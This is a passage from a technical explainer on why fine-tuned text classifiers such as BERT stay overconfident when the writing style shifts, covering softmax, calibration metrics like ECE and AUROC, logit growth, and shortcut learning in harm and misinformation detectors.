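# Overconfidence of fine-tuned text classifiers when the style of the text changes

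## Confidence, calibration and changes of style

A text classifier assigns each piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as a topic for a news story or "harmful" or "harmless" for a post. It also gives a probability for the label, which people use to decide which labels to accept and which texts a human should check. Classifiers are usually trained on one kind of writing and then used on another. Their accuracy falls on the new writing, but the probabilities may not fall with it.

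O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, used a language model to rewrite news summaries as social media posts. One summary, headed "Yahoo! Ups Ante for Small Businesses", is about price cuts on domain names and web hosting. The rewritten version opens with "NEWS ALERT", includes the phrase "is stepping up its game" about Yahoo! and ends with hashtags such as #WebHosting. The correct topic for both is Business. Suppose a classifier trained only on headlines labels the original Business with probability 0.98 and the post Sci/Tech with probability 0.97 (the texts are real, but the probabilities are invented). Someone who saw only these outputs would have no reason to trust the correct one more than the wrong one.

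### From language model to classifier

Classifiers of this type begin as pretrained language models, networks that have already picked up the regularities of a language from a large body of text. *BERT* (2018) introduced one such model and a recipe for adapting it that is still in use. As *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) describes it, the model takes in up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through 12 layers, and produces a vector of 768 numbers at a special first token, which stands for the whole text. An engineer adds one small layer on top. It multiplies the vector h by a matrix W with one row per label and adds a constant for each label:

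$$z = Wh + b$$

The result is one raw score per label, called a logit. Training on labelled examples then adjusts all the parameters, old and new, to raise the log-probability of the correct label. This produces a fine-tuned classifier. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) builds a detector of AI-generated Turkish news this way, with a two-row matrix.

Logits can take any value, so a further step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

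$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the Yahoo! post gets logits of 5 for Sci/Tech, 1 for Business, 0.5 for World and 0 for Sports. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7, 1.6 and 1, which sum to 153.8, so Sci/Tech gets a probability of 148.4/153.8, or 0.97. Adding ten to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. As Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, the exponential grows fast, so small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a great deal. With two labels, the label with the higher logit gets a probability of 0.73 when the difference is one, 0.88 when it is two, and 0.98 when it is four.

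Confidence is the largest of these probabilities, the one assigned to the label the classifier chooses. The softmax formula does not guarantee that this number matches the chance that the label is correct.

### Calibration and its usual measure

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made at 0.8, 80 should be right. Formally, with Ŷ the predicted label, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence,

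$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together. Lane (2025) observes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a single prediction is either right or wrong, so it can match its confidence exactly only if that confidence is zero or one. The mislabelled Yahoo! post therefore doesn't show that the classifier is miscalibrated. When a calibrated classifier answers with 0.97 confidence, it is still wrong three times in a hundred. A classifier that is wrong fifteen times in a hundred at that confidence is overconfident, meaning that its average confidence exceeds its accuracy, either over all predictions or within a stated range. A confident error is a wrong answer given with high confidence, which means above 0.9 unless another level is given.

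Researchers use a reliability diagram to see where a classifier is overconfident. They sort the classifier's predictions into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and plot each bin's accuracy against its confidence. Perfectly calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few texts.

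Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number and weights each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of predictions, |B_m| the number that fall into bin m, and acc and conf the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Take an invented topic classifier with 1,000 headlines and 1,000 posts to label, whose predictions fall into just two bins:

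| Register | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 900 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Headlines | 100 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Posts | 800 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.096 |
| Posts | 200 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.011 on headlines and 0.106 on posts. Overall accuracy drops from 0.932 to 0.810, while average confidence drops only from 0.943 to 0.916. The classifier makes low-confidence predictions slightly more often on posts, but not nearly often enough to match the drop in accuracy. In the upper bin, errors rise from 36 to 120, where a calibrated classifier would have made 24.

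In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned BERT to recognise pairs of Quora questions that mean the same thing, then tested it on pairs of tweets. Accuracy fell from 90.3% on Quora to 87.6% on Twitter, while ECE, computed over ten bins, roughly tripled from 0.027 to 0.085. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with more extensive pretraining, was better calibrated than BERT on Quora (ECE 0.023) but worse on Twitter (0.096).

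### What ECE hides

Because the formula uses absolute values, the ECE doesn't show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. If confidence and accuracy are swapped in the two rows for posts, 800 predictions average 0.85 confidence and 0.97 accuracy, 200 average 0.65 and 0.70, and the ECE is still 0.106. This second classifier is underconfident and would waste some of a reviewer's time, whereas the first is overconfident and would lead the reviewer to miss wrong answers. Some alternatives measure the two errors separately. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes a family of indices with one for overconfidence and another for underconfidence.

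Opposite errors within a bin can also cancel before the absolute value is taken. Suppose a bin contains equal numbers of headlines and posts, all classified with confidence 0.90. If 98% of the headlines and 82% of the posts are classified correctly, the bin is 90% accurate and adds nothing to the ECE. Lane describes a modified reliability diagram that detects this by splitting each bin into two groups of inputs, though few people use it. A simpler precaution is to compute ECE separately for each register. Errors can also cancel across labels, so a harm detector that is overconfident in its "harmful" predictions and underconfident in its "harmless" ones may appear well calibrated when the two labels are pooled.

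Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) object in *Beyond ECE* that ECE counts a gap of 0.05 the same at a confidence of 0.55 as at 0.95. At 0.55, the gap means an error rate of 50% instead of the expected 45%, which hardly anyone would notice. At 0.95, it means 10% instead of 5%, twice as many errors as expected. They propose replacing ECE with the calibrated size ratio, which weights each wrong prediction by 1/(1 − confidence) and divides the sum by the total number of predictions. An error at 0.97 counts for 33 and an error at 0.70 for about 3. A calibrated classifier scores about 1. If every prediction in the invented example has its bin's average confidence, the ratio is 1.3 for headlines, 4.2 for posts and only 0.33 for the underconfident classifier with the same ECE as the posts.

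That seems a clear gain for anyone worried about confident errors, but a single mistake by a human labeller could dominate the result, since one error at 0.9999 adds 10 to the ratio on a test set of 1,000. ECE has the opposite weakness because it averages within bins. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that a wildly wrong prediction may barely change ECE, and shows that the score also depends on the number of bins. Lane adds that for a classifier of fixed quality, measured ECE tends to shrink as the test set grows. Some of the difference between an ECE from 50,000 headlines and one from 800 posts may therefore come from sample size alone.

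### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Confidence can also be used to rank predictions, which doesn't require calibrated probabilities. If a moderation team can check only a tenth of the posts, it wants the classifier's mistakes to be concentrated in the least confident tenth. The usual measure of this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains error-detection AUROC as the probability that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Other papers, such as *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023), call the task failure prediction or misclassification detection. With ties counted as half, the invented classifier scores about 0.70 on headlines and 0.60 on posts,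 so in this example the ranking gets worse along with the calibration.

A well-calibrated classifier can still fail to separate its errors from its correct predictions. If it gives every post a confidence of 0.81, and that is its overall accuracy on those posts, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and the confidence doesn't help find errors. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) gives a toy example of the reverse, in which one model ranks predictions in the same order as another but reports 0.9 plus a tenth of the true chance of being right. All its confidences therefore lie between 0.9 and 1, and a coin-flip prediction gets 0.95. The model is badly calibrated, but its AUROC is unchanged. In general, rescaling confidences without changing their order doesn't change AUROC. With two labels, temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, is one such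 rescaling.

A classifier can be confident in its wrong answers and still tend to give its correct answers higher confidence. In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small sentiment classifier on film reviews, without a pretrained model. It got 11.9% of the test reviews wrong, with an average confidence of 0.74 in those wrong answers, but its confidence still separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82. Whether calibration or ranking matters more depends on how the classifier is used. A team that deletes every post scored above 0.95 because it can tolerate one error in twenty relies on calibration, while a team that reviews posts from the least confident upwards relies on the ranking.

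### Style, label frequencies and label meanings

Register is the way of writing typical of a setting, such as headlines, company filings or social media posts. A style shift is a change of register between the text a classifier learns from (the training register) and the text it later works on (the deployment register), while the task and its labels stay the same. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) gives the move from news to tweets as a typical case in which mostly the background features change, meaning properties such as formality that do not depend on the label. The paper adds that the features that do depend on the label often change at the same time.

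In the usual notation, a data set is a distribution over texts x and labels y, and this distribution can change in more than one way. In covariate shift, the mix of texts p(x) changes while any given text keeps its correct label. A pure style shift is one example.

A change in the share of each label, p(y), can also spoil calibration, even if the style of the texts stays the same. Suppose a harm detector was trained on data in which half the texts were harmful, and 90% of the texts it scored 0.9 for "harmful" were in fact harmful, which is odds of nine to one. If it is then used on a platform where 8% of texts are harmful, and the harmful and harmless texts each look as they did before, those odds are multiplied by 0.08/0.92 and fall to about 0.78 to one. A text scored 0.9 is now harmful only 44% of the time.

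The meaning of the label may also change, so that p(y|x) differs and the same text should get a different label. This happens in Desai and Durrett's move from Quora to Twitter. Two Quora questions count as paraphrases if they are semantically equivalent, but two tweets count as paraphrases if they share a link, even though people can post the same link with quite different remarks. Some of the tripled ECE may therefore reflect the new definition of "paraphrase", and it is impossible to tell how much from the published figures.

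Real moves between platforms mix all three, as in the toxicity tests that O'Brien and colleagues ran in 2024. BERT, fine-tuned on reader comments from a news platform, scored 88.5% on that platform and averaged 53.9% on three other collections. The drop may partly reflect unfamiliar writing, but the share of toxic comments also changed, from 8% in the original set to 38%, 42% and 82% in the others. A rule that called every comment harmless would have scored 92% on the original set and averaged 46% on the others. One of the other sets also collects implicit hate, which may not match what the news platform's labellers called toxic.

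Their news experiment comes much closer to isolating style because it uses the same 7,600 stories, 1,900 for each of four topics, both in their original form and as posts written by a language model. BERT's accuracy fell from 94.4% on the originals to 88.6% on the posts. However, the language model made up details, including an #Olympics2021 hashtag on a swimming story from a data set created in 2015, and nobody checked every post to confirm that its topic had not changed.

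## Why confidence stays high on unfamiliar text

A classifier trained to sort news into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech still returns one of those four topics, with a probability, when given a recipe for lentil soup. The softmax formula gives the known labels probabilities that add up to one, so there is no probability left for "none of these" or "unfamiliar writing". Confidence is lowest when all labels are equally probable, at 0.25 with four labels and 0.5 with two.

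A classifier could in principle signal that a text is unfamiliar by splitting its probability evenly among the labels. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) proposes this for texts that belong to none of the K known classes, so that each label gets 1/K. But with two labels, 0.5 is also the correct output for a familiar text that could equally have either label, so a reader can't tell from the score which case applies. Ordinary training also doesn't teach the even split, because every training text is familiar and has a single label with a target probability of 1.

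Softmax also discards the total amount of evidence, because it depends only on the differences between logits. For example, a headline full of business vocabulary might have a logit of 9 for Business and 4 for each other topic, while a post with hardly any recognisable vocabulary might have −1 for Business and −6 for each other topic. The difference is 5 in both cases, so both texts get the same confidence of 0.98.

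Kong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 15 of the 20 topics in the 20 Newsgroups collection and then tested it on 1,699 texts from the other five. BERT could only choose among the 15 topics it was trained on, so every answer was wrong, yet it gave many of them high confidence. Because these texts differed in topic rather than style, the result doesn't show how often a classifier lacks the right label for a restyled headline.

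### How training enlarges the logits

The lack of an "unfamiliar" output explains why the classifier has to pick a label. It doesn't explain why the confidence is 0.97 and not 0.4. Much of that comes from cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label y:

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

To see what training does to each logit, differentiate L with respect to z_k. The first term contributes −1 if k is the correct label and 0 otherwise. The second contributes e^{z_k} divided by the sum of exponentials, which is p_k. Together,

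$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k$$

where the target t_k is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. Gradient descent moves the parameters against this gradient, which tends to raise the correct label's logit and lower the others. With finite logits p_y never quite reaches 1, so the gradient never quite reaches zero, and training keeps pushing the logits apart on texts that the classifier already gets right.

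With two labels and a gap d between their logits, confidence is 1/(1 + e^{−d}):

| Logit gap | Confidence | Size of gradient | Loss if the label is right | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.127 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 5.01 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 10.00 |

Widening the gap from 2 to 10 changes no predicted labels, but it cuts the loss on a correctly classified text by a factor of about 2,800. It also raises the loss on a misclassified text, as the last column shows, but a classifier that gets its whole training set right never incurs that loss during training.

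In 2017, Guo and colleagues observed that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising the network's confidence. In one example, they trained a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Late in training, its loss on test images rose while its test error fell from 29% to 27%, so its probabilities were getting worse even as its labels improved. The network ended with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.127, compared with 0.049 for a five-layer network designed in 1998. ECE also grew with depth and width, and with weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality.

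*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that when some set of weights lets a linear classifier get every training example right, gradient descent makes the weight vector grow without limit while its direction settles down. No finite weights minimise the loss, because scaling up a correct solution always lowers it. The length grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only about doubles it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes late training as mostly growth in length, with a slow rotation of the direction. Fine-tuning usually lasts a few passes over the data and changes every layer, so the theorem indicates that training pushes a fine-tuned classifier towards larger weights but gives little information about how large they become.

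Unfamiliar text passes through the same enlarged weights. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) separates the logits into a length and a direction, and proves that increasing the length never changes the label and never lowers the confidence. The mislabelled Yahoo! post had logits of 5, 1, 0.5 and 0 and a confidence of 0.97. Halving the logits lowers the confidence to 0.76 and doubling them raises it to 0.9995, but the incorrect label, Sci/Tech, stays the same.

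Wei and colleagues then tracked the length of the logit vector during training on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of object. It grew both for those images and for photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. In one example, the network gave an object and a house number each a confidence of 1.0. After training with the length held constant, it gave them 0.66 and 0.14. Since only the loss had changed, this is better evidence for the role of logit growth than Guo and colleagues' comparisons between networks. However, this test differs from a change in style, because a house number belongs to none of the ten categories, while a restyled headline still has a correct topic.

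Logit growth cannot fully explain the overconfidence, because later classification networks don't all follow the 2017 pattern. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that the newest image models of the time, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration suffered less when the data changed. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully accounted for the difference, so the researchers pointed to architecture.

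The 2020 results on text look more like the older pattern. On the 15 familiar newsgroup topics, BERT was more accurate than a small convolutional network, 87.4% to 83.9%, but its ECE was also higher, at 0.095 against 0.040. Kong and colleagues blame the combination of a very large model and few labelled texts, here about 7,000. Their explanation seems plausible to me only in outline, since the two networks differ in much more than size.

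### Far from the training data

A separate argument, which applies however long the network is trained, concerns the shape of the function it computes. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLUs, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input, z = Vx + a.

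As an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in a single region, where z = αVx + a and the gaps between logits grow linearly with α. If the constants are negligible, a gap of 0.2 at x becomes 2 at 10x and 10 at 50x. Confidence rises from 0.55 to 0.88 to 0.99995, even though the training data includes nothing near the distant points. The theorem holds for almost every starting point, provided that no two labels have identical rows in V. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature delays the rise in confidence but does not prevent it.

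Hein and colleagues also show that a classifier can become less confident far from its training data. The outputs of radial basis function networks depend on how close an input lies to stored training examples, so their class probabilities approach an even split far from those examples.

The theorem does not carry over directly to BERT and similar models because it requires inputs of unlimited size. Hein and colleagues note that even images don't meet that condition. Text doesn't either, since its tokens come from a fixed vocabulary and BERT accepts only a limited number of them. Transformers, the family of networks to which BERT belongs, also contain layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors inside the network. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, describe it as removing a vector's average and then scaling the vector to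 length √d, where d is the number of entries (about 27.7 for BERT's 768 entries). A learned stretch and shift follow, but Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, shows that all the results still lie inside a bounded ellipsoid.

If the vector h that reaches the classification layer has bounded length, the gap between two logits has a ceiling:

$$|z_1 - z_2| \le \lVert w_1 - w_2\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert + |b_1 - b_2|$$

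Here w₁ and w₂ are the two labels' rows of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are their constants. Layer normalisation stops confidence from rising indefinitely as the text gets stranger, but the ceiling can still be very high. With h at length 27.7 and equal constants, two rows that differ by a vector of length 0.36 are enough to allow a gap of 10, which means a confidence of 0.99995.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error, one layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded on every input. Without it, outputs can grow to any size. In small curve-fitting experiments, the network without layer normalisation continued the trend in a straight line past the edge of the data, while the networks with it levelled off. These networks output numbers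 rather than probabilities, and an output can level off at a high value as easily as at a low one.

Some studies also find that confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight data sets, including Amazon reviews classified by DistilBERT, a compressed BERT. They measured unfamiliarity by how easily a simple model could tell the new inputs from the training data. The more unfamiliar the inputs, the closer the predictions came, on average, to the label shares in the training set. In their image networks, unfamiliar inputs produced vectors that overlapped less with the directions the weights respond to, so the signal shrank from layer to layer and the network's constant terms dominated the output. They report exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network, and say they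 cannot yet predict when the pattern holds. For image classifiers, *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) finds that confidence is unreliable far from the data in low dimensions but works moderately well as a sign of novelty in deeper networks.

Given these findings, Hein and colleagues' theorem is a poor guide to what usually happens, but classifiers can still be overconfident on unfamiliar text. Their confidence may fall too little, as it did on the invented posts earlier. Falling back on the training set's label shares is also not always cautious. With four equally common topics, each share is 0.25, but a harm detector trained on comments of which 8% are toxic would drift towards 0.92 for "harmless", so it could confidently pass a toxic comment written in an unfamiliar style.

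### What an ideal classifier does with style

So far high confidence on unfamiliar writing has looked like a defect. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, published in 2021, contains an argument that even an ideal classifier would show it. Write φ_b for the background features of a text and φ_s for its semantic features, the cues that do depend on the label. Bayes' rule then gives

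$$\begin{aligned} p(y \mid x) &\propto p(\phi_s, \phi_b \mid y)\,p(y) \\ &= p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(\phi_b \mid y)\,p(y) \\ &= p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(\phi_b)\,p(y) \\ &\propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y) \end{aligned}$$

The third line uses the assumption that background features are independent of the label. The factor p(φ_b) is therefore the same for every label and cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

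In an invented example, Business and Sci/Tech are the only topics and are equally common, and "domain names" appears in 2% of Business stories and 8% of Sci/Tech stories. A story with the phrase is therefore Sci/Tech with probability 0.8. If the story also has a hashtag, which one story in a thousand contains regardless of topic, the likelihoods under the two topics shrink to 0.00002 and 0.00008, but their ratio is still four to one. If only one story in a million had a hashtag, the text would be extremely unusual for the style of the training stories, and the probability of Sci/Tech would still be 0.8.

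The step from the first line to the second also requires style and cues to vary independently among texts with the same label. This condition often fails in real language. For example, "great" might be sincere in formal reviews and mostly sarcastic in casual ones. Even if casual reviews were positive just as often as formal ones, so that register alone gave no evidence of the label, an ideal classifier would still need the register to interpret the word.

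The paper illustrates the argument with simulated data that has 200 dimensions and two equally likely labels. In each semantic dimension, the values centre on +1 for one label and −1 for the other. In each background dimension, they centre on 0 for both. The ideal classifier is linear, with a weight of 2 on every semantic dimension and 0 on every background dimension. To simulate a change of style, the researchers moved all the background values by the same amount, then tried to use confidence to identify the shifted examples. This failed however they divided the 200 dimensions between semantic and background.

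With one semantic dimension and one background dimension, confidence stays high because it doesn't depend on the background value. An example with a semantic value of 1 has a logit gap of 2 and a confidence of 0.88, whether its background value is 0 or 50. A detector based on how probable the whole input is under the training data did respond to the shift in background. When the researchers changed the semantic features instead, confidence was generally the better detector.

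A fine-tuned classifier may not reach those zero weights. The update to the weight between feature i and label k is proportional to (p_k − t_k)h_i, as derived above, so if a feature is zero in every training text, its weights keep their initial values. BERT spreads features over 768 numbers, few of which are ever exactly zero, but the weights also stay unchanged along any direction in which the training texts have no component. If hashtags push h in such a direction, they can shift a post's logits through weights that training has not corrected.

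### When high confidence is justified

The derivation also shows that high confidence on a new style is justified only when the label cues are still present and predict the same labels as strongly as before. If the Yahoo! post still refers to prices and small businesses, and 98 in 100 posts with such cues are about business, then 0.98 is the right confidence, even if the hashtags are unfamiliar. This does happen in practice, since fine-tuned classifiers sometimes lose almost no accuracy when the subject and style of reviews change.

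Overconfidence requires something to go wrong with the cues. They may be missing, although that alone would not make an ideal classifier overconfident. Suppose 90% of headlines contain strong cues, which allow 98% accuracy, and 10% contain weak cues, which allow 60%. In posts, 60% contain strong cues and 40% contain weak ones. An ideal classifier would report a confidence of 0.98 on strong-cue texts and 0.60 on weak-cue texts, so its average confidence would match its accuracy, falling from 0.94 on headlines to 0.83 on posts. If logit growth has raised confidence on weak-cue texts to 0.90, the excess of 0.30 adds only 0.03 to the average gap between confidence and accuracy on headlines, where such texts are rare, but 0.12 on posts. The classifier was already overconfident about weak-cue texts, but a test on headlines would barely have shown it.

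The same cue can also mean something different in the new style. The word "killed" could be good evidence of violence in news reports, but it is praise in a post saying that a comedian "killed" last night. Even a classifier that was perfectly calibrated on the training style can be confidently wrong about such a post, because the probabilities it learned no longer hold.

A classifier may have learned to rely on a shortcut, a feature that happened to correlate with the label in the training data. If the new texts still contain that feature, the logits stay just as large even though the feature no longer predicts the label.

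## How classifiers learn style as evidence for a label

A classifier can learn a shortcut even when the training procedure has no fault. In many collections, some feature of the writing occurs more often with one label than with the others, and a classifier that gives the feature some weight gets a lower loss than one that ignores it. *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives word counts for a collection of tweets labelled toxic or harmless. One common swear word occurs in 878 toxic tweets and 46 harmless ones. Guessing "toxic" from that word alone would be right for 95% of the tweets that contain it, even though people also swear in delight or at their own bad luck.

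The gradient from the previous section shows how much weight such a word gets. For tweet i, let h_i be 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and let p_i and t_i be the predicted and target probabilities of "toxic". The weight stops changing when (p_i − t_i)h_i averages zero over the tweets, which means that

$$\sum_{i:\,h_i=1} p_i = \sum_{i:\,h_i=1} t_i$$

The probabilities for the 924 tweets with the word must add up to 878, an average of 0.95. If the word were the only feature, the logit gap for those tweets would be ln(878/46), or about 2.9. A real network has many other features and rarely trains to exactly this point, but training pushes it in the same direction. The equation also means that the classifier's probabilities for these tweets are right on average, regardless of why the word and the label occur together.

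Often a word occurs in the same training texts as the real reason for the label, and the loss is then the same whichever one the classifier relies on. Suppose that every threat in the training posts has a violent verb, and that no other post does. The features "violent verb" and "threat" are then 1 on the same posts, so only the sum of their weights affects the loss. A classifier with a weight of 6 on the verb and 0 on the threat fits these posts as well as one with 0 on the verb and 6 on the threat. The two classifiers would differ only on a text that has one feature without the other, and the training posts include no such text. Test posts from the same platform don't either, so the usual accuracy score doesn't show which classifier the engineer has.

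### One classifier, two kinds of error

A hypothetical harm classifier, trained on social media posts, relies only on wording. Its logit gap in favour of "harmful" starts at a bias of −4, then increases by 6 if the text contains a violent verb and by another 6 if it contains an insult.

| Text | Logit gap | Classifier's answer | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat that includes an insult | −4 + 6 + 6 = 8 | harmful, 0.9997 | harmful |
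| "Anyone selling a bike?" | −4 | harmless, 0.98 | harmless |
| "Gunman kills five at market" | −4 + 6 = 2 | harmful, 0.88 | harmless |
| A politely worded slander of a group | −4 | harmless, 0.98 | harmful |

The first two texts are typical of the training posts, and the classifier gets them right. The headline is a false alarm because a violent verb usually meant a threat in the training posts, whereas in news it usually describes a crime. The classifier misses the slander and gives it the same score as the question about the bike, because neither contains anything that the classifier has a weight for. Its confidence of 0.98 reflects only how rarely training posts without violent verbs or insults were harmful.

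These weights could be perfectly calibrated on posts, which would require 88% of the posts with a violent verb and no insult to be harmful, and 98% of the posts with neither to be harmless. Training also does little to correct the error on slander. A slander scored at −4 has a loss of about 4.02, but if only one training post in a thousand is like this, such posts add only 0.004 to the average loss.

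The two errors also differ in how easily a team would find them. If moderators check every decision made with confidence below 0.9, they will correct the error on the headline but miss the one on the slander.

Lu and colleagues' results with a fine-tuned BERT show both kinds of error. The model classified 93.5% of the test tweets correctly, but it mislabelled as toxic about two-thirds of the harmless tweets that contained swear words. Dialect words and the names of minority groups can cause the same error. Lu and colleagues also tested the model on 6,000 sentences that people had written for another study, in a more standard style than the tweets. Only 600 of these were toxic, and many of those contained no insult. BERT scored 91.3%, barely more than the 90% it would have scored by labelling every sentence harmless, and Lu and colleagues report that their models often labelled the implicitly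 toxic sentences harmless.

### Making register the shortcut

Swear words carry some meaning of their own, so these results don't show whether a classifier would also learn from a more diffuse feature such as formality. To test this, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, had a language model rewrite Yelp reviews in a formal or casual register. They made formal rewrites more common at higher star ratings, from none of the one-star reviews and a quarter of the two-star reviews up to all of the five-star reviews. They fine-tuned BERT on these reviews, then tested it on one set with the same link between formality and rating and another with the link reversed, so that the one-star reviews were the formal ones.

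BERT's accuracy fell from 60.8% on the first set to 41.5% on the second. In a similar experiment on short comments sorted into four emotions, it fell from 89.1% to 30.2%. Damage from rewriting can't easily explain the gap, because both test sets consist of rewritten texts. Zhou and colleagues warn, however, that rewriting may have changed the true rating of some middling reviews.

Larger models also did worse when the link was reversed. Zhou and colleagues compared models by macro-F1, the average across labels of a score that combines the share of a label's texts that the model finds with the share of its assignments of that label that are right. BERT lost 0.22 on the reviews and 0.49 on the emotions. Three fine-tuned Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, lost between 0.03 and 0.25 on the reviews and more than 0.3 on the emotions. The newest of them did worse than BERT on the reviews.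 Weakening the link in the training data generally made the drops smaller.

A training method designed to find the words responsible for a label roughly halved BERT's drop in accuracy on the reviews, to 0.10, and reduced it to 0.19 on the emotions. But when the link between register and label still held, the method scored lower than BERT, by about 0.10 on the reviews and 0.22 on the emotions. Some of its apparent robustness may therefore come from starting with lower accuracy. The experiment shows that register can determine the label a classifier predicts, but Zhou and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so it doesn't show how certain the wrong answers were.

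### House style and false news

Misinformation detectors may learn such a link by accident if their true and false stories come from different places. In *SoK*, a review of research on misinformation detection, Xiao and Mayer (2023) reran a published detector trained on 45,000 news stories, half of them true and half false. The detector, a network without a pretrained language model, classified 99.5% of the stories correctly. All the true stories came from Reuters, and each had a tag such as "BEIJING (Reuters)" that the false ones lacked, but accuracy was still 98.7% with the tags removed. Xiao and Mayer suspected that the detector had learned subtler marks of Reuters house style, the conventions that a news organisation applies to all its writing.

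In one test, researchers took excerpts from 100 Reuters articles and 100 New York Times articles published in May 2023 and made half of each set false by swapping names, negating verbs and changing statistics while keeping the style. For example, they changed a Reuters report that Chinese factory activity had "contracted faster than expected" to say that it had expanded faster than expected, and swapped the figures for April and May. Classifier accuracy fell from 72.7% on the original Reuters articles to 50.7% on the half-falsified set, and from 67.3% to 49.2% for the New York Times. Guessing would score 50% on either half-falsified set.

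On the New York Times set, the detector labeled 73.5% of the false articles as true, as expected if it treated an authoritative style as evidence of truth. But on the Reuters set, it labeled nearly every article as false, including all the true ones, which a detector that had learned Reuters style as a sign of truth should have labeled as true. These error rates also conflict with the earlier figure of 72.7%, because the true half of the edited set consists of articles from the original set. Xiao and Mayer did not examine which features of style affected the detector's labels.

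The edits are also good evidence that the detector wasn't checking facts, but only weak evidence that it relied on house style in particular. A detector that receives only the text cannot determine whether Chinese factory activity rose or fell in May 2023. Most of the cues it could rely on, whether house style, subject or vocabulary, survive the edit, so it will tend to give the true and false versions the same answer. In another test, the detector labelled 94% of 250 invented articles in imitation Reuters style as false. That result doesn't strengthen the case for house style, because a detector that called nearly every Reuters article false could be expected to do the same.

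### Low calibration error with shortcuts

The equation at the start of this section implies that a classifier can rely on a shortcut and still be well calibrated on its training register. *The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2025) looks for this combination in five fine-tuned models, including BERT and RoBERTa. The eight tasks were to classify news by topic, questions by type, sentences by grammatical acceptability, film reviews by sentiment, and tweets by sentiment, emotion, irony and hatefulness.

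Their measure compares two lists of tokens. For each prediction, they found the three tokens that contributed most to it, using a method called integrated gradients, which adds up the effect of each token as the input changes step by step from blank to the full text. They also ranked all tokens by how strongly they went with each label in the data, with the score

$$\text{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

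which is high for a token w that is both common with label y and more typical of y than of other labels. If a prediction's leading tokens were also in the top 5% for the predicted label, they counted the prediction as based on a shortcut.

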